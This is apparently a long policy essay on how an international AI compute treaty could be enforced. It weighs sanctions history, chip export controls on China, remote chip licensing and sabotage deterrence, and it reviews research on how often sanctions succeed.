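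Mussolini's government used the time to promote self-sufficiency and asked Italians to donate their gold wedding rings, in a campaign that raised more than 30 tonnes of gold. The economy still suffered, and Italy devalued the lira by about 41% in October 1936. France and Switzerland had devalued days earlier, so sanctions were not the only cause.

An oil embargo in November 1935 might have caused shortages in Italy by early March, two months before the Ethiopian capital fell. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later reported that Mussolini said an embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. This account is second-hand and probably exaggerated. American companies could also have undermined the embargo, since the United States was not a League member. Still, the League's handling of Italy is a good example of a sender withholding its most damaging measure until the target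 had already won.

Iacoviello notes that the threat of League sanctions encouraged Germany to make its economy resistant to blockade during the 1930s. A weak first response can therefore help both the current violator and future ones prepare.

### Russia, 2014 to 2026

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union restricted long-term lending to Russian companies and exports of some energy and military technology. They did not freeze the Russian central bank's reserves or remove Russian banks from the SWIFT payment-messaging system, and they warned that they would impose more sanctions if Russia advanced further. Russia did not return Crimea, but Itskhoki and Ribakova think the warning probably helped to stop it from advancing further that year, which is evidence in favour of graduated sanctions.

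Over the next eight years, Russia kept its debt low, built up reserves and developed its own payment systems. Western governments sanctioned Russian banks one after another between 2014 and 2019. According to *Crime and Punishment*, by Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena, this let banks that expected to be next adjust in advance. Itskhoki and Ribakova compare the result to a vaccination. Western governments made poorer use of the time, and Europe's reliance on Russian energy, if anything, grew.

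In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Biden administration repeatedly threatened swift and severe sanctions. *Winning the Race of the Red Queen* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher sanctions, reports that Moscow had already modelled the likely shock and planned its response. Within days of the invasion, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves and removed several Russian banks from SWIFT. The rouble fell, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%. The central bank lost $38.8 billion of reserves in five weeks, but the markets were stabilising by April.

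Oil and gas exports paid for much of the recovery. The European Union's ban on seaborne Russian crude took effect only in December 2022, and its ban on refined products followed two months later. High energy prices and a fall in imports gave Russia a record current account surplus of $238 billion in 2022, about six times the reserves it had lost in those five weeks. By official figures, which Itskhoki and Ribakova treat with caution, the economy shrank by only 1.2% in 2022 and grew by 3.6% in 2023.

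Egorov, Makarin and Nigmatulina calculate in *Trade Sanctions* (2025) that Western export bans covered goods worth 36% of Russia's prewar imports. But many goods, including military components, still arrived through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates at higher prices. Russia also assembled a fleet of tankers outside Western control, which helped it avoid the $60 price cap on its crude. The discount on Russian oil fell from a peak of $30 a barrel to about $10 by 2024. The United States did not block Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, until October 2025.

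Sanctions and the war together cost Russia an estimated $128 billion in export revenue by 2024, but Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026) estimates that the sanctions on Russian crude could have been about 70% more effective if China and India had acted independently of Russia, or if the coalition had made them a better offer. On that estimate, the coalition had much to gain from winning over these two large buyers, which speed alone would not have achieved.

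Supporters of a severe start can fairly object that nobody tried one in 2022, because the first sanctions on Russia exempted energy. Itskhoki and Ribakova think it plausible that comprehensive, well-enforced sanctions would have caused an economic crisis and made the war much harder to sustain, though they doubt that sanctions alone could have ended it. But the energy exemption also weakens the case for severity as practical advice, because even an unusually united coalition responding to a major invasion exempted the exports that mattered most.

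### Why a severe start can fail

Iraq in 1990 is a better test. The UN Security Council imposed a near-total embargo four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and almost every country took part. In December 1990 Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott predicted in the Washington Post that the embargo would work. Iraq stayed in Kuwait until a military coalition drove it out in early 1991. The embargo had lasted less than six months when the bombing began, so it may have needed more time, but its severity did not produce a quick concession.

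Allies rarely agree to impose severe sanctions at the start. Hufbauer complains in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* that American and European leaders generally ignored the advice to act forcefully at once, preferring to build larger coalitions. They had a reason, since harsh sanctions can cost allies a lot, and the target finds new suppliers more easily when those allies don't take part. A government may have to choose between a heavy penalty that the target can evade and a lighter one that most of its trading partners will enforce.

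A severe start also uses up the penalties that a graduated system would hold in reserve. The United States could still threaten further penalties over Russia in 2023, including penalties on foreign banks that helped Russia evade sanctions, but only because its opening measures had been incomplete. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Time to Recalibrate US Sanctions for Human Rights* quotes a critic who thinks governments should choose among targeted sanctions according to the gravity of the offence. In the critic's view, Western leaders have instead imposed them all together, causing great economic harm and achieving little politically.

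A desperate target may also escalate. *How not to sanction* (Drezner, 2022) argues that sanctions in the late 1930s and early 1940s helped start and widen the Second World War. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and effectively cut off Japan's main source of oil. Japan had limited oil stocks and could not replace American supplies by trade, so it was close to the ideal target for a sudden shock. It attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A government that faced ruinous sanctions over a forbidden AI model might similarly rush to finish it, especially if it expected the model to give it a military advantage.

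### Matching pain to resolve

Richard Nephew, the lead sanctions expert on the American team negotiating with Iran, offers a way to choose between a light start and a heavy one. In *The Art of Sanctions* (2018), he treats sanctions as a contest between the pain a sender inflicts and the target's resolve to bear it. The sender should work out what the target values, where it is vulnerable and what minimum concession to accept. It should then increase the pain on those vulnerabilities, keep checking whether resolve is weakening and state clearly what would bring relief. It should also be ready to admit that the strategy has failed.

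In the worked example, the target's resolve stayed at 6, but Nephew expects resolve to change, partly in response to the sanctions themselves. If a sudden blow of 10 rallied the public and raised resolve to 11, the target would hold out, whereas a blow of 7 that left resolve at 6 would succeed. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, draws a similar lesson from 20 American cases. She considers adaptation inevitable but advises senders to apply enough pressure to have a political effect without hardening the target's resolve.

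Nobody can observe a target's resolve directly. A light first penalty may reveal something about it, as Ayres and Braithwaite intended with their enforcement pyramid, but a resolute target gains time while the sender learns. The harm from starting lightly against a resolute target depends on how quickly it can adapt.

Unlike in the example, where the harm declines steadily as the state adapts, a chip embargo would probably hurt more over time. A state planning to break a compute limit could buy its chips first, and an embargo would not affect those already in its data centres. The state would fall behind later, as those chips aged and other countries bought better ones. Financial sanctions could damage the economy within days, but the government might still finish a short training run before it felt enough pressure to stop.

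Severe sanctions would be most useful as a threat made before any training run began. Treaty members could agree on a package of penalties in advance, so they would not have to assemble a coalition after a breach. The MIRI draft has no such package. Automatic penalties would be more credible, but members would need much stronger evidence of a violation before triggering them, because a mistaken accusation would also trigger the full package.

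## The case for withholding chips or disabling data centres instead of punishing

A government under sanctions can always accept the penalties, whether they started light or heavy, and finish its training run. Supporters of denial want to remove that choice. A state without enough chips can't exceed a compute limit however determined it is, so other states don't have to judge its resolve, convince it that their threats are real or promise it sanctions relief.

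MIRI applies this argument to countries outside its proposed agreement, whose projects would matter much less if they had few chips. It thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips.

But a supply cut-off leaves the violator with the chips it already owns, and better algorithms reduce the compute it needs to train an equally capable model. A state with 10,000 H100s would need 29 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If it can't buy more chips and loses a tenth of them to wear each year, it will have 8,100 after two years. If algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, an equally capable model will by then take only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which the remaining chips can do in four days. MIRI expects a state with few chips to need many years of its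 own research to cancel the coalition's advantage, which is more plausible if the state can't copy algorithms from elsewhere. Full denial would therefore need a way to disable existing chips as well as withhold new ones.

### Where suppliers could cut off a violator

American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of them, in only a couple of plants. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. TSMC then packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

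| Stage | Main suppliers | How to close it to a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies | Refuse to sell finished chips or design software |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Refuse orders from designers with links to the violator |
| Lithography | ASML | Refuse to sell machines, parts or maintenance |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Refuse to sell memory for use with other processors |
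| Rented computing | Data centre operators | Refuse to serve the violator's companies |

The United States can close several of these points even where the supplier is foreign, because its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest halting production at any plant whose output inspectors can't track. They think this is feasible because there are so few plants and a secret one for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build. But halting TSMC's production would also cut off the supply of chips to everyone who obeys the limit.

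These restrictions take effect at different speeds. Within months, a ban on finished chips stops a violator's data centres from growing. A ban on lithography machines may take years to matter, because a chipmaker can keep using the machines it has, though it will struggle without parts and maintenance. Only refusing to rent out computing power could interrupt a training run already in progress.

### Chips that need a licence to run

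Remote licensing would let a regulator disable chips after their sale. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would check for a valid licence and disable the chip when the licence ran out. The regulator could stop a violator by refusing to issue a new one. In a 2024 design by James Petrie, the operator can load the licence as a signed code, so the data centre needs no internet connection. Petrie thought Nvidia's H100 might support a basic version through a firmware update, but that someone with physical access and the right equipment could defeat it.

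The regulator could disable a tenth of a country's chips first and more later, and could restore them within hours if the accusation proved false. Sanctions require a coalition to agree to act, but chip licences expire unless renewed, so a deadlocked coalition would stop the violator by default.

Deciding who would issue the licences is hard. If each government licensed its own chips, a violator would renew its own licences. If the United States and China both had to approve every licence, either could shut down the other's AI industry during a trade dispute. This may be why the idea is less common in treaty proposals than in technical papers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include offline licensing and four include a kill-switch, which disables a chip on command.

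Buyers are also wary of hardware that a foreign government could turn off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors. A government considering breaking a limit would have even more reason to buy or build chips without a shutdown mechanism.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Sabotage needs no cooperation from chipmakers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a government that bid for AI dominance would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb the data centre. To make deterrence more stable, the paper recommends that governments explain beforehand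 how they would escalate and keep data centres away from cities.

Sanctions make a forbidden project more expensive, while the threat of sabotage reduces its expected benefit. Suppose a finished model would be worth 60 to a government, but rivals have a 90% chance of destroying it before it is finished. The attempt is worth only 6, minus whatever the government spends on it. This threat can deter a government that would accept almost any economic loss in return for a working superintelligence.

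The obvious danger of disabling data centres is retaliation. A forum critic noted in *Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom* that the listed methods include attacks on power plants and threats to assets unrelated to AI, and asked whether this amounted to a "Hot War". In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND questioned whether a system built on preventive attacks could be stable between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critiques in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that suitable measures can make those threats less dangerous.

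States may behave as predicted, but that doesn't make any particular attack safe. The sabotage least likely to start a war is also the easiest to recover from. A developer whose training run has been corrupted can restart from a saved copy and lose perhaps a week. Destroying the data centre would cause a much longer delay, but the target would probably regard it as an act of war.

### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

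The best real test of denial is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. It began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Chinese companies bought weaker Nvidia chips that the rule still allowed. A year later BIS adopted a stricter measure of performance and extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls.

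In its final days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip imports by most countries. The basic limit would have been about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country until the end of 2027, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. BIS also told chip foundries and packaging companies to check their customers more carefully, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

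The Trump administration then tightened some controls and loosened others. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In May it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). By August it had allowed H20 sales again. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The total computing power of these exports could not exceed half of what American customers received (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*), but that limit would still allow a great many chips.

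Chinese companies had meanwhile begun renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips because the 2023 rule did not clearly forbid them to sell computing power to Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now does. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Shipments to those four countries and Brazil also need a licence, with exceptions for American companies. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

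This rule comes closer than its predecessors to disabling existing hardware, since an operator may need a licence for chips installed years ago if it starts renting them to a Chinese company. The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover computing services, and Congress has not passed a bill, which BIS supported, to let it regulate them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of the rule.

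The threshold would also be too high for the strictest compute limits. A company that rented 750 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, though it would need more than a year to reach 10^25.

### Smuggling and penalties for firms

Lind and Mastanduno cite a press investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in the early months of Trump's second term. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy about 32,000 chips. Smugglers probably charged more, so the real number may be lower. Still, a cluster of 32,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

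Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may take years to expose it. Smugglers can also hide chips in ordinary luggage, and thousands of chips are enough for a supercomputer.

BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation, according to Compute Law Blog. That is about the price of 12 H100s. If twice the value of the transaction is higher, BIS can fine the company that amount instead. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, and the design-software company Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university. Such fines give established companies a reason to be careful, but they do little to deter a shell company that expects to close within weeks.

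Under the new rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such restrictions would be sanctions in support of denial, so they would bring back the problem of persuading a government to change its behaviour.

### How much the controls slowed China

The clearest signs of delay come from Chinese AI companies. Moonshot, which trains its Kimi models mainly on chips rented abroad, has released a major model about every six months. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all overseas computing power, and that capacity inside China could not make up the loss. Another developer, Z.AI, may have to postpone its next flagship model until early 2027 or later. The Business Times' *US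 chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carried the report, adds that Moonshot wants to rent more capacity in Europe. The predicted delays are forecasts by anonymous insiders, made within days of the rule taking effect, but they are consistent with what is known about Chinese hardware.

Chinese-made chips remain scarce. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Lind and Mastanduno write that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, produced advanced chips with older lithography machines, but that a much smaller share of its chips were usable than of TSMC's. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks Chinese manufacturers still struggle to supply enough capacity for training (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

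The gap between the best public American and Chinese models is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 65 on an index of general ability, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The article suggests that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to 9. But the index had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models did slightly worse, which may explain part of the difference in scores. American companies also have stronger unreleased models.

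Chip controls don't explain the whole gap. American companies have also made it harder for Chinese developers to train on the output of American models, a technique called distillation, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed these restrictions for Z.AI's delay. Before then, distillation may have hidden some of the chip controls' effect by letting developers progress with less hardware.

The controls probably slowed Chinese developers by months rather than years, and they did not keep China below any of the proposed compute limits. After the controls had begun, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with three times the computation that MIRI would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million AI chips to China. If each chip matched an H100 and one project could use them all, China could reach the highest proposed ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, in 26 days. The American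 government never intended its controls to enforce a ceiling, and denial would have to go much further to do so.

### Concessions and substitution

There is little evidence that the controls changed Chinese policy. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials complained about distillation, and their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). China relaxed its restrictions on critical minerals in 2025, reportedly in exchange for access to the H20 and other American technology. But it had imposed them partly in response to American controls, so the United States mostly gained relief from retaliation.

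Lind and Mastanduno think such bargains weaken denial. If the purpose is to keep chips from a rival, selling them in return for something else defeats it. A treaty coalition would have to decide beforehand whether a violator could regain its supply by stopping a forbidden run. Offering that would give the violator a reason to stop, but it could then buy more chips for its next attempt.

The controls have given Chinese companies strong reasons to use domestic chips. Zhipu (Z.AI) and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese laboratories would increasingly have to rely on domestic hardware, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Huawei has also built a chipmaking-equipment research centre with about 30,000 employees.

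It is less clear how much of this would have happened anyway. China set up its main state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. The controls increased demand for domestic chips, but the restrictions on equipment and memory made those chips harder to produce. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 measures as an attempt both to delay Chinese AI and to hold back China's chip industry.

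Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to supply restrictions later. Triolo sees 2027 as the critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, an important means of denying chips to China will be much weaker by the time it is needed to enforce any compute treaty.

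### When the target can cut off supplies too

China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. China then stopped exporting rare earths to any country, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and of ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military importance. By August the two governments had eased some of these measures.

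A similar exchange followed that autumn. On 29 September BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own. On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths and magnets. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended those controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports.

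China therefore won the suspension of one American rule and helped to reverse another. The controls on the most advanced chips remained, and the United States tightened access again in November 2026. Retaliation made withholding chips more expensive and less predictable, particularly for countries that lost rare earth supplies in a dispute they had not started. Those countries might hesitate to join the next round of controls.

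Retaliation of this kind is fairly rare. Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* examined threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005 to see whether the target imposed sanctions on the sender within a year. The main sample contains 73 cases. Weaker senders faced a higher risk of retaliation, but support from an international organisation partly offset that risk by making retaliation look less justified and suggesting that other states might join the sender. In 2015, for example, the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States, which did not retaliate even though its economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined.

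These findings support denial through a treaty body over denial by one government. They are less reassuring about a dispute with China, because Mertens measures power mainly by the size of an economy, which misses control over a scarce input such as rare earths. Under the MIRI draft, China could also veto the decision that would give a cut-off its legitimacy.

### What the Cold War controls achieved

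From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through an informal body called CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It had no treaty, but its decisions applied to every member at once. Lind and Mastanduno think it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it covered a short list of military goods. By the 1970s members were granting thousands of exceptions a year.

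The Soviet Union also stole much of what it couldn't buy. A CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The US Defense Department estimated that these efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg also sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which helped them make quieter submarine propellers.

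Historians disagree about how well CoCom worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it worked "for all intents and purposes". Lind and Mastanduno accept that it probably delayed Soviet progress, but give more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to spread and improve the technology it acquired. The Soviet Union also remained a dangerous military rival throughout. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A delay of several years is useful in an arms race and would be very useful to a coalition that needed time for safety research, but it would be a failure if a single forbidden project would be a catastrophe.

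Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to be harder to sustain than those on the Soviet bloc. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet ones were. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than a tenth of CoCom members' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands, home of ASML, doesn't face a direct military threat from China. Washington also negotiates with each supplier separately, and Chinese companies used the delay between American and allied announcements to stockpile chips and lithography machines.

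A compute treaty could fix the last of these problems by requiring every supplier to stop sales on the same day. If China joined, it would also have its own reasons to keep chips from everyone else. But all the other difficulties would return if China became the violator, and by then it would have had more time to build its own supply chain.

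## How often sanctions win concessions

Withholding chips would not stop a government that already owned enough, so a compute treaty would still depend on persuading some violators to halt. Since the 1980s, researchers have counted how often economic pressure changes a government's policy. Their estimates of the success rate range from under 5% to 56%, largely because they disagree about what counts as a sanction or a success and whether to include threats.

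### Forty successes or five

The 1990 edition of the study by Hufbauer, Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott covers 115 cases that began between 1914 and 1990. The researchers scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success (Jentleson 2000, *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*). The lowest result that counts is a partial success with a modest contribution from sanctions (3 × 3 = 9). A complete success to which sanctions made only a minor contribution is excluded because it scores 8 (4 × 2).

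Forty cases counted as successes, a reported rate of 34%. The rate was 52% when sanctions were meant to destabilise a government, 33% when they were meant to bring about a modest change of policy and 25% for most kinds of major change.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes and counted only five of them as successes. He required that the target had conceded a significant part of the demand, that the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions beforehand, and that no other explanation for the concession was more credible.

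| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Rhodesia's white government gave way to a guerrilla war |
| The target made no real concession | 8 | Egypt refused international control of the Suez Canal |
| The dispute was purely commercial | 6 | The United States wanted compensation for property that Peru had seized |
| The evidence cannot settle it | 3 | The Dutch left Indonesia facing both a loss of American aid and a war they could not win |
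| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China after India closed part of the border |

Pape considered three of the five remaining successes trivial. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners, Canada left its embassy in Tel Aviv, and El Salvador kept three convicted murderers in prison. Another of the five was South Korea's decision to cancel a nuclear reprocessing plant, which Pape credited to sanctions mainly because he lacked firm evidence for another explanation.

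Five successes in 115 cases is just over 4%. Pape thought that only 85 of the cases were proper sanctions episodes, which raises the rate to 6%, or 9% if the three unclear cases also count as successes.

Some of Pape's verdicts are open to dispute. He attributed the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to American financial pressure on the pound. He generally credited force when a concession came soon after a military threat and long after the sanctions, unless the target's leaders had said otherwise at the time. This is a reasonable way to test whether sanctions work alone, but it gives them no credit for weakening a target that then conceded to force. Jentleson thinks that some of Pape's criticisms are stronger than others, and that many outcomes had several causes that researchers cannot separate.

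The same problem would arise under the MIRI draft, where nobody could easily tell whether sanctions or the threat of force had persuaded a violator to give in.

### What the two sides meant by success

Elliott replied that she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions contributed to the outcomes senders wanted, not whether sanctions caused them. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Elliott's question is more useful for a coalition that would combine sanctions with inspections, chip embargoes and the threat of sabotage, while Pape's is better for one that hopes to avoid force altogether.

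Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, objects that a success rate alone cannot show whether a government should use sanctions. He would also consider how much the sender and the target each lose, how much the sender cares about the issue and how difficult the demand is. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which one man buys a bullet and his enemy buys a bulletproof vest. If the vest was expensive, the bullet was a good investment even though it hurt nobody. Pape replies that if the target suffers but still refuses, the sender has failed.

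Baldwin also compares sanctions with the alternatives. Estimates of how often military force succeeds for the side that starts it range from 40% to 72%, but they usually exclude losses from the fighting. Suppose a concession is worth 100 to the sender, sanctions have a 10% chance of winning it with losses of 4, and war has a 50% chance with losses of 70. The sender can expect a net gain of 6 from sanctions and a net loss of 20 from war, so it should choose sanctions even though they will probably fail. Jentleson accepts the comparison but warns against using sanctions by default, because the drawbacks of war are not evidence that sanctions will work.

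Baldwin's wider definition is of limited use for a compute limit, because a violator can accept the penalty and still finish training its model.

### Larger and newer datasets

Three later projects counted differently. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) included threats that the sender never carried out. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) used the fourth release of the Global Sanctions Database, which covers only sanctions that took effect. *Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2016) covered UN sanctions aimed at particular people, companies or goods, and scored them separately for coercing the target, constraining it and signalling disapproval.

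| Source | Cases | Meaning of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | 115, 1914–1990 | Combined score of 9 or more | 34% |
| Pape | 85 of the same cases | Concession with no better explanation | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412, 1945–2005 | Target gives in, at least partly | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, broad | The same 1,412 | As above, or a negotiated settlement | 41% |
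| Felbermayr and colleagues | 1,547, 1950–2023 | Total or partial success, from public documents and the sender's announcements | About 40% for human rights demands |
| Biersteker and colleagues | More than 60 UN episodes since 1991 | Scored separately by purpose | About 10% for coercing, a little over 25% each for constraining and signalling |

In the rates from Morgan and colleagues, 388 cases that were unfinished or had no known outcome count as failures. Leaving those cases out raises the strict rate to 37.5% and the broad one to 56%. Almost half of all the cases in Morgan and colleagues' data are trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. In another 71, the United States threatened members of the International Criminal Court to get them to sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution. Signing such an agreement is a far smaller concession for a government than giving up a weapons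 programme.

The Global Sanctions Database has the opposite problem with unfinished cases. Of the 455 cases in which the sender cited human rights, about 40% were total or partial successes, 5% ended in a settlement, 15% failed and 40% were still in force. Successes make up 40% of all cases but two-thirds of those that have ended. Governments also have a reason to announce success when they lift sanctions they are tired of, and Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such announcements when they come after many years.

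In his review for CNAS, Peksen puts the academic consensus on the success rate of conventional trade and financial sanctions at about 40%, but this counts any meaningful change in the target's behaviour as a success. Felbermayr and colleagues say earlier large studies found success in around a quarter of cases.

The UN figures come closest to the distinctions that matter for compute. In these cases, sanctions limited what a target could do more than twice as often as they won a concession. Many of the targets were armed groups or governments at war, which may be unusually hard to coerce. Still, a coalition that only needed to constrain a target would have better odds than one that needed a concession.

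### The threats that never became sanctions

Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that expects to give in eventually does better to do so before they start. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly on targets that have already refused to give in. Because of this selection effect, studies that look only at imposed sanctions make sanctions seem weaker than they are.

Suppose a sender threatens sanctions 100 times. In 40 cases, the target gives in at once. The sender drops 20 of the remaining threats and carries out the other 40, of which 10 win a concession. Imposed sanctions have succeeded 25% of the time (10 of 40), but the policy as a whole has succeeded 50% of the time (50 of 100). If the prospect of sanctions also deterred another 50 governments from provoking a threat, the policy worked in 100 of 150 cases, but no dataset would include those 50 governments.

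The relevant rate for designing a compute treaty is the success rate of the whole policy, which also counts governments it deters from breaking the limit. Violators that ignore the threat concede 25% of the time once sanctions begin. If a violator has refused but it isn't yet known whether the sender will impose sanctions, the chance of a concession is only 17% (10 of 60).

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) tested for the selection effect in 195 disputes over trade barriers, workers' rights and environmental protection. American law requires officials to make threats formally in such disputes, so threats left a record even when they worked quickly. The counts below show how often the target made a significant concession and carried it out.

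| Subject of the dispute | Threat only | Sanctions imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Workers' rights | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The pattern is the same in all three groups, although the difference for trade barriers is not statistically significant. Every threat came from the United States, and none concerned a target's security. Drezner argues that higher stakes would lower the success rates without changing the pattern. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how large the gap would be in a dispute over a strategic programme.

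The gap appears smaller in the data from Morgan and colleagues. Under their broad definition of success, threats alone succeeded in 262 of 567 cases (46%), while imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 of 845 (37%). This comparison is rough because some sanctions began without any threat and the calculation treats unknown outcomes as failures.

Selection can also make sanctions look more effective than they are. Drezner notes that a sender may never threaten a target it expects to refuse, and those cases are also missing from the data. A treaty body would have less freedom than other senders to choose its targets. If it had to respond to every serious violation, including those by the most stubborn governments, it should expect a lower success rate.

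### Why some targets give in

Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used the data from Morgan and colleagues to study why some threats work. Their main finding, from 280 disputes that ended at the threat stage, was that threats succeeded more often when the expected cost to the target was higher. The dataset grades this cost from press reports as minor, major or severe, and each step up multiplied the odds of success by about 5.9. If a threat with a minor expected cost had a 20% chance of working, one with a major expected cost would have about a 59% chance. Most of the threats were at the minor end of the scale, so the data are weaker evidence about the severe threats that a compute treaty might need.

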